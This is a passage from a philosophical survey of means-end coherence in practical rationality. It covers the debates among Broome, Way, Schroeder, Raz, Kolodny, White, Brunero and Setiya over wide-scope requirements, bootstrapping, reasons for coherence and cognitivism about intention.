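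Broome does accept detachment when the first part is something that nobody can change. In a passage Piller quotes, Broome uses this to explain promises. Morality always requires that, if you have promised to do something, you do it. Once you have promised, you can't change that fact, so it follows that you are required to do what you promised. This also explains why a promise binds people more tightly than an intention does. You can usually stop intending to go to Paris, but you can't change the fact that you promised to go. The cases where you can't stop intending cause problems discussed later.

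### Reasoning without an "ought"

On Broome's account, people can reason from ends to means even if, like the ruler, they can't conclude that they ought to intend the means. *Practical Reasoning and Inference* describes reasoning as a process in which some of a person's attitudes cause her to acquire a new one. The reasoning is practical when the new attitude is an intention. In Broome's example, someone intends to attend a conference and learns that she must register in advance. She can reason her way to an intention to register without thinking "I ought to register."

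So we should assess the reasoning separately from the intention it produces. The ruler might reason correctly from his end and his belief to an intention to kill, and still ought not to have that intention. The same is true of beliefs. Kiesewetter and Worsnip describe Ali, who believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly. If he infers that he can fly, there is nothing wrong with the inference, but he should instead have stopped believing that he is Superman.

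Correct means-end reasoning goes from the end to the means. The wide-scope requirement has no such direction, since a person can satisfy it by changing any of the attitudes it mentions. Critics think this lack of direction is a flaw.

### The symmetry objection

Suppose the swimmer who intends to race but not to register persuades himself, without evidence, that the organisers will probably let him in anyway. He now satisfies the wide-scope requirement as well as if he had decided to register, but this seems an illegitimate way to satisfy it.

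Schroeder (2008), in *Means-end coherence, stringency, and subjective reasons*, raises a similar objection using beliefs about what one ought to do. He imagines an "Ultra-Rationalizer" who never acts on her conscience, and instead changes her mind about what she ought to do whenever she isn't going to do it. She never has the forbidden combination of believing that she ought to do something and not doing it, yet she plainly differs from someone who follows their conscience.

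Kiesewetter and Worsnip report that Way, Brunero and Broome have all replied that separate rules govern which attitudes a person may base on which. The swimmer may base an intention to register on his intention to race, but he may not base a belief about the organisers on the fact that he can't be bothered to register. On this reply, if he forms the belief that way, he satisfies the requirement of coherence but breaks one of these separate rules.

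Schroeder answers replies of this kind by arguing that if you ought to do either of two things, and ought not to do the second, then you ought to do the first. So if the Ultra-Rationalizer ought not to change her belief, she ought to do whatever she believes she ought to do, and her conscience becomes infallible. This is a serious problem for wide-scope views about conscience, but it is much less serious for means and ends, because a person can also give up the end. Suppose the ruler has excellent evidence that only murder will keep him in power, so he ought not to give up that belief. He also ought not to intend the murder. By Schroeder's pattern of argument, the ruler ought to give up his end, which is surely the right result. Schroeder himself says that his objections are more pressing for conscience.

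Way's version of the requirement removes part of the symmetry. Leaving aside the up-to-you clause, as he does, and using N just for the belief that m is necessary for e, it is:

> N → R(Ie → Im)
>
> If A believes that m is necessary for e, then rationality requires of A that, if A intends e, A intends m.

Here the belief is outside the brackets and the end is inside them. If the swimmer stops believing that he has to register, the requirement no longer applies to him, which is different from complying with it. He can comply only by registering or by dropping the race.

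Some critics would say that dropping the race is also more like escaping the requirement than complying with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* lists this as a further asymmetry, and Way leaves it for another occasion. The ruler's case suggests that this asymmetry isn't much of a defect, because giving up power is the best thing he could do and an account of coherence should allow it.

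### Ends that a person can't give up

Kieran Setiya, drawing on earlier work by Patricia Greenspan, raises a problem for the view that people *ought* to satisfy the wide-scope requirement. Suppose the ruler is psychologically unable to stop intending to stay in power or to change his mind about what it takes. Then he can be coherent only by intending to kill his rival. If people ought to take the necessary means to whatever they ought to do, he ought to intend the killing, so the bootstrapping problem returns.

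Joseph Raz gets a similar result without assuming that the ruler can't abdicate. He argues that if you have a reason to bring about either of two things, you have a reason to bring about each, since each would satisfy the original reason. So a reason to be coherent would give the ruler a reason to intend the killing even if he could abdicate instead. Broome objects that you have a reason to relieve your hunger, and killing yourself would relieve it, but this hardly gives you a reason to kill yourself.

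Broome also has a counterexample to Setiya's principle, which Way reports. You ought to see the doctor, and you can't do so without taking the day off work. But if you took it off, you would spend it watching television. So you ought not to take the day off, even though it is a necessary means to something you ought to do. Way replies that taking the day off isn't *enough* to get you to the doctor. Restricting the principle to means that are both necessary and sufficient avoids the counterexample, and the stuck ruler's intention to kill meets both conditions.

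Another solution is Bratman's view that people have a reason to be coherent because coherence is part of governing themselves. On this view, the reason lapses when someone has lost control of an end. But Brunero points out that the ruler might not know he has lost control of his end. He might reflect carefully, decide to kill his rival, and seem to be governing himself throughout.

The simplest solution is to drop the claim that people ought to be coherent, because without it, it no longer follows that the stuck ruler ought to intend the killing. Broome (2007), in *Is rationality normative?*, reports finding no satisfactory argument that a requirement of rationality gives anyone a reason to comply with it. Broome's rule about unchangeable facts might still apply to the ruler, in which case rationality would require him to intend the killing. That is uncomfortable, but it is a much weaker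 claim than that he ought to intend it.

### Way's defence

Way doesn't want to go that far. He thinks being rational means responding to what would be reasons if your beliefs were true, so he needs there to be a reason for coherence, at least when people know the relevant facts. He proposes that you should either stand in line or give up on the rollercoaster because standing in line is necessary for riding. That fact is a reason not to intend to ride without also intending to stand in line.

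He then argues that reasons of this kind don't pass from one attitude to another as they would have to for Setiya's problem to arise. He relies on a distinction between "state-given" and "object-given" reasons, which Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle illustrates. A billionaire offers you a million dollars for *intending* to drink an unpleasant toxin. The prize, if it is a reason at all, is a state-given reason for the intention, because it makes the intention worth having. The fact that the toxin would make you ill is an object-given reason against the intention, because it concerns the drinking.

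Way's test case is Harry, who has good reason to give money to charity but can't bring himself to intend to do so unless he also intends to tell his colleagues. Telling them will do no good and will probably annoy them. So Harry has an object-given reason to intend to give but none to intend to tell, even though he can't have the first intention without the second. If the reason for coherence is also object-given, the stuck ruler can have a reason not to combine his end with inaction without having a reason to intend the killing.

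This blocks the argument but depends on a distinction that, as Way admits, nobody has stated precisely. One might also doubt that the reason is object-given, since reasons to intend usually come from reasons to act, and there seems to be no reason to [stand in line if you ride] when you couldn't ride without standing in line. Way replies that some reasons about intentions don't come from reasons to act. If a show starts in an hour a thousand miles away, the fact that you can't get there counts against intending to see it, even if it is odd to speak of reasons against doing the impossible.

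Way accepts that being coherent isn't always what you ought to do. If a demon will kill you unless you intend some end and do *not* intend the means, the threat gives you a powerful state-given reason to be incoherent. Way's intuition is that you ought to be incoherent in this case, though he thinks doing so would still be irrational.

### Schroeder's subjective reasons

Schroeder thinks the wide-scope view is mistaken, and that a person who intends an end is under pressure to intend the means in particular. His explanation starts with two senses of "ought". In a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a man believes his glass contains gin, but it contains petrol. He ought not to drink it in the objective sense, but he ought to in the subjective sense, because taking a sip would be the thing to do if his belief were true.

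In Schroeder's example, Zach intends to hire an assassin to murder his wife and believes that hiring one requires paying him. Schroeder first assumes that people who intend to do something believe they ought to do it. If Zach's belief that he ought to hire the assassin were true, hiring him would be what Zach objectively ought to do, so it is what he subjectively ought to do. If a person ought to do something, he also ought to take the necessary means, so given his belief about payment, Zach subjectively ought to pay. If he also believes that he will pay only if he intends to, he subjectively ought to intend to pay. This last belief serves the same purpose as Broome's up-to-you clause, but it is already part of the argument, so Schroeder doesn't need to add a special condition.

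Setiya objected that if Zach is right about needing to pay, a view like this implies that he *objectively* ought to pay. Schroeder answers that this conclusion depends on two of Zach's beliefs. Even if Zach is right that he needs to pay, he is wrong that he ought to hire an assassin, so nothing follows about what he objectively ought to do.

The weak point is the assumption that people believe they ought to do what they intend. Someone choosing between two identical cartons of milk doesn't believe she ought to take the left one. Schroeder says that once she has picked it, her choice gives her a tiny extra reason to take it, but Broome denies this. A ruler might also intend to stay in power while believing that he ought to resign. If he ignores the necessary means, he is as incoherent as anyone else, even though he doesn't believe he ought to stay.

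Schroeder revises the account because of a third case, which involves three envelopes. One contains $200. Of the other two, one contains $300 and one is empty, but you don't know which. The sensible choice is the sure $200, even though you know one of the others would be better. Schroeder therefore replaces "ought" with "reason", so that someone who intends to do something need only believe she has a sufficiently weighty reason to do it. He suggests that similar changes could handle the case of the ruler who thinks he should resign, but he doesn't claim to have defended the assumption in any form.

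The revised account has an advantage over Broome's, because reasons also pass to means that merely help. The man in the hotel lobby has a subjective reason to take the cab and another to take the bus. These reasons don't by themselves explain why he must choose either the cab or the bus, but Broome's requirement doesn't apply to him at all.

### What the commitment amounts to

Suppose Ana intends to go to Lisbon and believes that she will get there only if she intends now to buy a ticket. On the narrow-scope reading, rationality requires her to intend to buy the ticket for as long as she intends to go and holds that belief. If she cancels the trip, the requirement lapses without her having met it.

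On Broome's reading, a person planning a trip is committed only to not keeping that plan while believing that she needs a ticket and not intending to get one. She could meet this commitment by buying the ticket or by staying at home. Way would agree that she could meet it by staying at home, but not that she could meet it by simply ceasing to believe that she needed a ticket.

For Schroeder, being committed means that buying a ticket makes sense given the reasons Ana believes she has for going. If she is wrong about those reasons, she might have no objective reason to buy one.

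## Is means-end coherence a real requirement?

Broome, Way and Schroeder disagree about how an end commits a person to the means, but they all think it is irrational to keep the end and neglect the means. Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny doubt that a special rule about means and ends explains this. People usually have reasons for their ends, and the same reasons usually support the means, so anyone who responds well to reasons will tend to intend both. If someone intends only the end, she may have misjudged her reasons somewhere, and saying that her intentions don't fit together may add nothing to that explanation.

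### Raz's Facilitative Principle

Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, begins with reasons and leaves out people's ends. His Facilitative Principle says that someone with an undefeated reason to do something has a reason to carry out any one of the possible plans that would help her do it, but only one. A reason is undefeated if no competing reason beats it. If she has an undefeated reason to be in Oxford, she has a reason to drive there, take the train or bus, or beg a lift from a friend.

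A plan must have a reasonable chance of working in the actual circumstances. Suppose someone has a reason to visit her grandmother on Easter Island today, but a strike has stopped all the flights. She still has a reason to visit, but no reason to buy a plane ticket. The original reason must also not be outweighed by a reason to do something else instead. Suppose three films are worth seeing, but she has time for only one. If two are equally good and the third is worse, she has a reason to buy a ticket for either of the better two, but not for the third.

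Whether a person has a reason to take a means doesn't depend on what she is aiming at. Raz's example is Annabel, who has a two-year-old and cares about nothing except her career. Feeding the child isn't one of her ends, but she has a reason to feed him, and it would be strange to deny that she also has a reason to buy food. A would-be murderer's goal of killing someone, however, gives him no reason to buy poison. Broome is sure Raz is right about this.

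Goals still affect our reasons indirectly. Running a marathon on August 20th matters a great deal to someone trying to run one every day that month, while anyone else would only find out what a marathon feels like. Raz explains this with conditional reasons. Everyone has a reason to run on the 20th *if* they are engaged in a worthwhile project that requires it, and the runner meets that condition. A worthless project wouldn't give the runner such a reason, however devoted to it they were.

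### What Raz calls a myth

Raz believes that incoherent people do something wrong, although the title of his paper suggests otherwise. He imagines a woman who has decided to buy a car and knows that she can't buy it without making an offer, but says she has no intention of ever making one. Raz agrees that something has gone wrong here, whether or not the car is worth buying.

He thinks the fault lies in how her mind is working, not in the set of attitudes she ends up with. She has what he calls an "executive defect", which makes her a less effective agent. The defect may lead to better results. If a poisoner dithers until his victim has left town, everyone should be pleased, but the outcome is luck and the poisoner is still functioning badly.

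Raz can therefore call the woman irrational without claiming that she has a reason to repair her attitudes. He compares her to someone with contradictory beliefs. If you discover a contradiction in your beliefs, you know that at least one of them is false, but not which one, and you might lose more than you gain by giving them all up. Philosophers have long known that the premises of the sorites paradox (one grain of sand isn't a heap, and adding a grain never turns a non-heap into a heap) lead to absurd conclusions. They still believe the premises, and Raz thinks they are right to.

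Raz thinks it is a myth that rationality about means and ends is a special kind of rationality with its own standards. For example, one teacher might believe that she ought to care about teaching well, but not care. Another might care and believe that detailed comments on essays are essential, but be unable to make herself write them. Only the second neglects the means to an end she has, but both are weak-willed, and Raz thinks they fall short of the same standard. Chronic indecision can likewise stop a person from adopting an end or from pursuing one. He suspects that philosophers have treated the means-end case as special partly because it seems to need no objective values, which many of them distrust, and partly because animals pursue goals without being able to reflect on them.

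The view that coherence is purely a matter of functioning well faces a difficulty. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, we can also assess a person's eyesight by how well it functions, yet incoherence seems to call for a response as well as a poor assessment. People who notice that they have neglected the means to their ends feel some pressure to do something about it, and a friend who pointed out the neglect would be advising them to change.

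### Kolodny's demand for a reason

In "Why Be Rational?" (2005), Kolodny asks what reason anyone has to be coherent just for the sake of coherence, and such a reason is surprisingly hard to find.

If coherent people get more done, that is at best a reason to be *disposed* to be coherent, and a reason to have a disposition isn't a reason to act on it every time. It may be good to be a punctual person, but that doesn't give you a reason to arrive on time for a meeting that has been cancelled. Kolodny also doubts that the disposition is so useful, because a person can become coherent by changing the wrong attitude just as easily as by changing the right one.

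Another obstacle is that the reason would have to apply to both beliefs and intentions, since a person can restore coherence by changing either. Reasons for belief are evidence that the belief is true, while reasons for intention concern what is good or desirable about the action. It isn't obvious that any single consideration could be a reason of both kinds.

Kolodny concludes that coherence only *seems* to have authority over us, and he explains this appearance with the transparency account. Suppose someone tells the swimmer who intends to race that it would be irrational not to register. According to Kolodny, this only draws the swimmer's attention to something he already believes, that he has decisive reason to register. The demand seems forceful to him because of his own judgment about his reasons, and that judgment could be mistaken. Perhaps he ought to rest his injured shoulder instead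 of racing.

This is an error theory: it rejects a common belief and explains why people hold it. "The Myth of Practical Consistency" (2008) extends the approach, though there Kolodny mainly discusses people who intend two things they believe they can't both do. For means and ends he relies on Raz, whose view he summarises as being that the supposed requirement is a by-product of our sensitivity to reasons. This summary makes Raz sound more sceptical than he is, given what he says about the woman and the car.

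The transparency account works well for the swimmer, who thinks he ought to register. It works much less well for people who believe their reasons count against what they intend. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman intends to kill her boss and believes that she must poison the office coffee to do it. She knows that she ought to give up the whole idea, but she forms the intention to poison the coffee instead. This goes against both her reasons and her own view of them. In one respect, though, her attitudes now fit together better than they did, and the transparency account cannot capture that improvement. The encyclopedia offers no reply on Kolodny's behalf, and it is hard to see what the reply would be, short of denying that she has improved in any respect.

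*Rationality, Normativity, and Transparency* also argues that the account fails to explain why rationality appears to bind us, and Kolodny published a response in 2009. According to *The Normativity of Rationality*, a review of Benjamin Kiesewetter's book of the same name, Kiesewetter raises a different objection, that you can't justify a requirement of coherence by pointing out that people who break it are ignoring reasons they *think* they have. He shares Kolodny's doubts about coherence, but he thinks we have to explain what is wrong with incoherent people by appealing to reasons they really have.

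### Is one attitude always at fault?

For that explanation to work, the sceptic has to show that every incoherent person has a particular attitude that she ought not to have, or lacks one that she ought to have. The madman who intends to start a nuclear war but doesn't intend to launch the missile is an easy case, since he ought not to intend the war.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out an argument that means-end coherence is a real requirement. The argument starts with a woman who intends an end, believes she will achieve it only if she intends a certain means, and doesn't intend the means.

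1. Suppose there is nothing wrong with her belief. Evidence leaves no room for choice, so if it isn't true that she ought *not* to believe something she is considering, she ought to believe it. She therefore ought to have this belief.
2. Suppose there is nothing wrong with her end either. If intentions are as strict as beliefs, she ought to intend it.
3. A person ought to intend something only if she ought to do it. So she ought to achieve the end.
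4. If she ought to achieve the end, and ought to believe that this depends on her intending the means, then she ought to intend the means.

Since she doesn't intend the means, she has made a mistake about the belief, the end or the means. Her intentions don't fit together, but on this argument that is just a sign of the mistake.

The second step is the weak one. Suppose a shopper ought to buy a can of beans, and there are two equally good cans on the shelf. She is free to take the left one, but it isn't true that she *ought* to take it. Suppose she also intends to take the left can and believes that she will get it only if she intends to step to the left, but doesn't intend to step to the left. She is as incoherent as the madman, even though there is nothing wrong with any of her attitudes taken separately. Her belief is true, she is free to intend to take the left can, and she is free not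 to intend to step to the left, because she could step to the right and take the other can.

Way, in *Intentions, Akrasia, and Mere Permissibility*, calls the sceptic's view "disjunctivism" and thinks that it fails for this kind of reason, but he accepts it for akrasia, which is believing that you should do something and not intending to do it. He defends the principle that if it is permissible for you to believe that you should do something, you should do it. Philosophers who think that only true beliefs are permissible must accept this principle, because a permissible belief that you should do something would then be true. Way argues that most other philosophers should accept it too, since facts about what we should do are supposed to guide us, and they could hardly do so if a well-supported belief about them misled us. An akratic person has therefore either formed a belief she shouldn't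 have or failed to intend something she should. The shopper doesn't believe that she should take the left can, so this reasoning doesn't apply to her. Way adds that the problem is equally serious for Schroeder's account.

Schroeder's idea that picking something creates a small extra reason to take it would help here, but Raz can't use it because he denies that intentions create reasons.

### Judging the intentions together

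A sceptic can do better by assessing the shopper's intentions as a pattern. Sometimes you can't say whether there is reason for one intention without knowing about another. For example, hanging out the laundry makes less sense if you are also going to water the garden. The sceptic can argue that the shopper ought to realise she doesn't intend to step to the left, and conclude that she won't get the left can. On this argument, intending to take it is then pointless, and a pointless intention has at least some drawback. She would do better to intend neither the can nor the step than to keep intending the can alone.

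This gives the right result about the beans without implying that she ought to take the left can in particular. It is close to Broome's wide-scope requirement because it rules out a combination of intentions, but here the combination is bad because one of the intentions is useless, not because incoherence is bad in itself.

The argument assumes, however, that the shopper ought to realise she doesn't intend to step to the left. People often fail to notice what they don't intend, and saying that they always ought to notice is a strong claim. If a distracted shopper isn't obliged to know this about herself, the argument doesn't show that she has gone wrong, though she is surely still incoherent.

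People can also stop being incoherent without doing what they ought to do. Suppose the swimmer ought to race and ought to register, but he gives up on racing and stops thinking about registration. He has done none of the things he had most reason to do, yet he seems to have complied with something he was violating before. If the only rules concern which attitudes he has reason to have, it is unclear what he has complied with.

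Here the sceptic can borrow an old puzzle about duties. If you ought to post a letter, then perhaps you ought to post it or burn it, because you can't post it without doing one or the other. If you burn it, you have in a sense done one thing that you ought. In the same way, if the swimmer ought to intend both the end and the means, then perhaps he ought to be coherent, because he can't intend both without being coherent. By becoming coherent, he has done one of the things he ought. But the encyclopedia points out that the same reasoning applies to staying incoherent. The swimmer can't intend the means without its being true that he either intends the means or is incoherent, and he can make that true just by staying incoherent. Nobody would count that as progress, so the sceptic still needs to explain why the swimmer's change of mind does count.

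### How reasons pass from ends to means

The four-step argument depended on another idea, that if a person ought to achieve an end, she ought to take the necessary means. This idea and Raz's related Facilitative Principle are both about how reasons for an end transmit to the means, and every simple version of such a principle has counterexamples.

If the flight to a job in Alaska costs more than the job pays, someone who ought to take the job still ought not to fly there. She may still have *some* reason to fly, but with worse means even this kind of claim sounds wrong. Few people would say that someone with hunger pangs has a reason to kill himself to end them, or that a reformer has a reason to kill the old don who votes against everything. Raz and Schroeder reply that such claims sound wrong only because there is no point in mentioning a reason that other reasons overwhelmingly outweigh.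 If they are right, Ana's reason to be at her brother's wedding in Lisbon also gives her a slight reason to tell the airline that she is a student, though she has far better reasons not to.

Some necessary means are unlikely to achieve the end. In a 1986 paper by Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, Professor Procrastinate ought to review a book, and he can't review it unless he accepts the invitation. But if he accepts, he almost certainly won't write the review. Suppose Professor Dispatch has the same invitation and would write the review promptly. It seems that Dispatch ought to accept and that Procrastinate perhaps ought not to, even though neither can write the review without accepting.

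Kiesewetter defends the principle against this case. If we say that Procrastinate ought to accept and write the review, and also that he ought to decline, then he can't do everything he ought to do. Kiesewetter considers this a serious problem, and we can avoid it by insisting that Procrastinate ought to accept, because he ought to write the review and is able to. That is a reasonable view about the professor's duties, but an editor who knew that he procrastinates would still ask somebody else.

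Other means help to cause the end but aren't needed. A doctor is certain to give a patient Drug 1, which will relieve the pain. If she also gave Drug 2, it would first cancel the effect of Drug 1 and then combine with it to make a third drug, which would relieve the pain instead. Drug 2 would then help to cause the relief, but the doctor seems to have no reason to give it. We can't explain this by saying that the drawbacks of giving Drug 2 outweigh her reason to give it, because she shouldn't bother however small the drawbacks are.

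The table lists six simple principles, each with a case that makes trouble for it.

| What the principle implies | For necessary means | For sufficient means |
|---|---|---|
| If you ought to achieve the end, you ought to take the means | Professor Procrastinate | The expensive flight to Alaska |
| A reason for the end is an equally strong reason for the means | Professor Procrastinate, the old don | Drug 2, suicide to end hunger |
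| A reason for the end is some reason for the means | The old don | Drug 2, suicide to end hunger |

The principles give worse results when someone applies them twice. In an example by Ryan Millsap, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kenny is preparing a Marie Antoinette display that needs both bread and cake. Baking a loaf is a necessary means to the display, and baking a giant loaf is a sufficient means to baking a loaf. But a giant loaf would use up all the flour, leaving none for the cake. Millsap also shows that the two weakest principles together can justify anything. Suppose you have a reason to phone your mother. To phone her, you must either phone her or juggle. Juggling is sufficient for phoning her or juggling, so the principles then imply that you have a reason to juggle.

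These examples show that the sceptic can't complain that requirements of coherence are mysterious while treating how reasons pass from ends to means as simple and well understood. Reasons do sometimes pass from ends to means, and it would be absurd to deny it.

### White on having several good options

Stephen White's *Intention and Prediction in Means-End Reasoning* raises the same kind of problem for Raz with a more ordinary example. Someone has a free afternoon in Chicago and could visit his friend Gilly or see a Van Gogh exhibition. Both would be good, but he has time for only one. Gilly lives to the north, and the museum is to the south. If reasons pass from ends to means regardless of what he intends, he has a reason to walk north even after he has decided on the museum. But walking north would then be a waste of time.

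Kolodny's principle seems to handle this. On his view, a reason for an end gives you a reason to take a step only if the step has some chance of helping to bring the end about, and the strength of the reason depends partly on how likely that is. Intentions matter because they help to predict what you will do. A man who intends to go to the museum isn't going to visit Gilly, so walking north won't help him visit her. The principle also explains why Procrastinate has less reason than Dispatch to accept the invitation.

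White objects that this brings back a milder form of bootstrapping. Suppose the man has a much stronger case for seeing Gilly, perhaps because she is ill, but decides to see the Van Gogh anyway. By Kolodny's principle, he now has a good reason to walk south and little or no reason to walk north. Just by choosing the worse option, he has strengthened his reasons for taking the means to it. White accepts that intentions help us predict our own behaviour, but he rejects using a prediction that rests on our own choice to show that we have good reason to do what the choice requires.

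White's objection is persuasive about the man in Chicago, but anyone who agrees with it should reconsider Procrastinate. If people can't strengthen the case for a means by choosing the wrong end, it is odd that Procrastinate can weaken the case for accepting just by being unlikely to write. One possible difference is that Procrastinate may be unable to change his habits before the deadline, whereas the man can turn around at the next corner.

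White's own solution is to change what instrumental reasons are reasons *for*. The pleasure of seeing Gilly is a reason to walk north *in order to see Gilly*, not a reason simply to walk north. A man who walks north on his way to the museum isn't doing that, so the reason doesn't apply to his walk. White compares this to the case of someone with a 9 a.m. meeting, who has a reason to arrive a few minutes before nine. Arriving then is one way of arriving before noon, but she wouldn't be acting on her reason if she arrived at eleven.

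He also gives a moral example. Someone has equally strong reasons to join a protest and to visit his mother in hospital, but can't do both. He does neither and stays home watching *Seinfeld*. It would be disingenuous for him to justify skipping the protest by saying that he couldn't have visited his mother if he had gone. That fact is a reason to skip the protest in order to visit her, but he didn't visit her.

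For means that aren't strictly necessary, White looks at whole courses of action. If a series of steps would achieve a worthwhile end and contains nothing superfluous, a person has a reason to take each step as part of that series and for the sake of that end. This seems to handle several earlier cases. Drug 2 is superfluous, and Kenny's giant loaf doesn't belong to any series that ends with both bread and cake. Procrastinate has a reason to accept in order to write the review, but not to accept and then do nothing.

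White's proposal explains a good deal of means-end irrationality in terms of reasons alone, which may give the sceptic some help. If the man intends to see the Van Gogh and walks north to get to it, he is doing something he has no reason to do. But many incoherent people do nothing, like the man dithering in his hotel lobby. A man who intends to see the Van Gogh and stands on the corner all afternoon isn't taking any step for a bad reason, so White's principle doesn't by itself explain what is wrong with him.

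### Is there a reason to be coherent after all?

Some philosophers try to give the reason for coherence that Kolodny asks for. Bratman appeals to self-governance, which he thinks people have an intrinsic reason to achieve. He treats coherence as part of self-governance and not just a helpful habit, so each incoherent episode is itself a failure of self-governance. This avoids the gap between having a disposition and acting on it. The same reason also covers both beliefs and intentions.

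But a reason that other reasons can outweigh still doesn't explain why incoherent people seem to violate something *every* time. It's also unclear how much is at stake in small cases, since it would be an exaggeration to say the shopper has lost control of her life by not deciding to step to the left.

Way has proposed that the reason is wasted effort. Intending an end takes attention, since you keep track of your progress and look out for opportunities, and that attention is wasted if you never intend the means. But Raz, criticising a different view, had already pointed out that someone who intends nothing towards her end isn't putting effort into it. In that respect she may be better off than someone who coherently pursues something impossible.

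Alex Worsnip places the reason earlier, when a person is still deciding what to do. He thinks the incoherence of a combination of attitudes is a reason to treat it as off-limits in deliberation. The shopper can consider taking the left can and stepping left, or taking the right can and stepping right. She shouldn't weigh "take the left can without intending to step left" as a third option. This seems a good description of how sensible people deliberate. It also doesn't imply that the ruler has a reason to intend his rival's death, only that he shouldn't consider keeping power without that death as long as he thinks it necessary.

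The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of why there is a reason to deliberate like this. Worsnip's answer is that it is simply fitting. That would hardly satisfy Kolodny, who could say that the shopper should ignore the third possibility for the ordinary reason that it won't get her any beans. Worsnip also says more about people who are deliberating than about people who never start.

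Brunero's explanation doesn't need a reason of this kind. The swimmer intends to race and believes that he will race only if he intends to register, which he doesn't. If his belief is true, he won't race and his intention will fail, and if he does race, his belief was false. Beliefs are supposed to be true and intentions are supposed to succeed, so one of the two attitudes is bound to fail by its own standard. The same holds for the shopper, even though each of her attitudes is permissible, and for the woman who wants to kill her boss. Once the woman intends to poison the coffee, her attitudes no longer guarantee a failure. This explains how she has improved in one respect without suggesting that she ought to have formed that intention.

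That is an advantage over the transparency account and over the search for a single faulty attitude. But Raz's point about contradictions also applies to Brunero's explanation. Knowing that one of your attitudes must fail doesn't tell you which to change, and Raz would deny that it gives you a reason to change any of them. So Brunero can say what is wrong with incoherence, but hasn't shown why a person should care about it on a particular occasion. The cases of the shopper and the poisoner are good evidence that there is a standard of means-end coherence, but nobody has given a convincing reason why people must always meet it.

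In *The Normativity of Rationality*, Kiesewetter argues that a requirement with no reason behind it is obscure. This is one of his main arguments against people who retreat to the view that there are such requirements. They may be less obscure than he suggests. A sentence can be ungrammatical even if the speaker has no reason to care about grammar, and perhaps a plan can be incoherent even if the planner has no reason to care about coherence. But the comparison leaves out the pressure people feel when they notice their own incoherence, which is stronger than most people's feelings about grammar.

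*The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* argues that Raz's objections turned out to be special cases of wider doubts about whether any kind of coherence has authority, including coherence among beliefs. Most philosophers now agree that if rationality has any basic coherence requirements, means-end coherence is one of them.

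## Is the requirement really a rule about belief?

We might not need to find a reason to be coherent if people with incoherent intentions also always have incoherent beliefs. Hardly anyone doubts that something is wrong with a person who believes that it is Monday and that the museum closes on Mondays, but doesn't believe that the museum is closed today. Cognitivism about instrumental reason is the view that the demand for means-end coherence comes from rational demands on belief. If it is true, the swimmer who intends to race but doesn't intend to register is making much the same mistake as the person with incoherent beliefs about the museum.

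The idea goes back to Gilbert Harman in the 1970s. According to *Why Cognitivism?*, Harman thought that belief distinguishes intention from desire, hope and wishing. On his view, you can't intend to win a race unless you believe that you will, though you can hope to win without expecting to. He also thought that ordinary reasoning about facts aims to make your beliefs more coherent and better at explaining one another. If every intention involves a belief, planning has to meet the same standard, and one principle covers both kinds of reasoning.

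### Setiya's derivation

Kieran Setiya applied this idea to means and ends in his 2007 paper "Cognitivism about Instrumental Reason". He wants to explain a requirement close to Broome's. Rationality requires that, if you intend an end and believe you won't achieve it unless you take a certain means because you now intend to, then you now intend to take that means. The words "because you now intend to" play the same role as Broome's up-to-you clause. Setiya tries to derive this requirement from another that has the same if-clause but ends "then you *believe* that you will take the means because you now intend to".

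Brunero, in *Cognitivism about Practical Rationality*, sets out a slightly simpler version of the derivation. Applied to the swimmer, it goes like this:

1. The swimmer intends to race tomorrow.
2. Intending to do something involves believing that you will do it. So he believes that he will race.
3. He also believes that he will race only if he intends to register.
4. Rationality requires that, if you believe P and believe that if P then Q, you believe Q.
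5. So rationality requires the swimmer to believe that he intends to register, or else to give up one of the beliefs in steps 2 and 3.

Philosophers call the rule in step 4 closure. In the same symbols as before, it is:

**R[ (Bp ∧ B(p → q)) → Bq ]**

Here p is "I will race" and q is "I intend to register". Taken literally, closure would require people to believe every trivial consequence of their beliefs, which nobody does. This objection hardly matters for the swimmer, because he has thought about registration for weeks.

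He can become coherent again by giving up either of two beliefs, as the wide-scope reading implies. If he stops believing that he will race, then by step 2 he no longer intends to race. If he stops believing that racing depends on his intending to register, he is no longer neglecting a means he thinks necessary. The remaining option, in which he keeps both beliefs and comes to believe that he intends to register, is a problem for the derivation.

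### Believing that you intend something

Means-end coherence requires the swimmer to intend to register (Im), but the derivation uses closure, which requires him only to believe that he intends to (B(Im)). These can differ because people can be wrong about what they intend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Bratman. You planned to go shopping on Friday, then decided to go on Thursday instead, but have temporarily forgotten the change. You intend to go on Thursday but believe that you intend to go on Friday.

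A cognitivist could close the gap by insisting that nobody can believe they intend something without intending it. Bratman doubts that we are infallible about this, and we seem to make mistakes about our other attitudes. Setiya accepts that people can have false beliefs about their own intentions, but argues that such a belief is irrational in this case by the standards that apply to beliefs. If the swimmer wrongly believes that he intends to register, he satisfies closure but makes a different theoretical mistake. This is easier to accept if an intention is a kind of belief, as Setiya thinks, because the swimmer is then wrong about one of his own beliefs.

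But a false belief isn't usually incoherent. Someone who misremembers the date of a battle may still have beliefs that fit together. The encyclopedia says that cognitivists need to explain why a false belief about one's intentions is different. Brunero also thinks a person can be unaware that she lacks an intention, or mistaken about it, without any incoherence among her attitudes.

Even if Setiya could show that the false belief is irrational, it doesn't seem to be what is wrong with the swimmer. Suppose a friend convinces him that he never intended to register. He now knows himself better, but he still has no plan for getting into the race. A cognitivist can reply that he has started to violate closure, so his beliefs are still defective. But his plan has been missing the same thing all along, and it is strange to say that his mistake changed kind when his friend spoke to him.

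Brunero considers excusing such people. We already excuse people who don't know that a means is necessary, and people who, like the doctoral student, trust that they will form an intention later, even if they are wrong. So perhaps a false belief about what you intend *now* is an excuse too. Cognitivists would then not need to find a second theoretical mistake, but this excuse is hard to accept for the swimmer, who needs the intention now.

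### Intending without expecting

The derivation also depends on step 2, that people believe they will do what they intend. In Bratman's best-known counterexample, a man intends to stop at a bookstore on his way home, but he knows that once he is on his bicycle he tends to ride straight home without thinking. So he doesn't believe that he will stop, but he doesn't believe that he won't, either.

Bratman also describes someone who intends to carry out a rescue that involves several difficult steps. She is confident that she will do her best at each step, but a lot could go wrong, and she wouldn't say that she will succeed. Unlike the man on the bicycle, who doubts that he will do what he has planned when the time comes, she doubts that her efforts will work.

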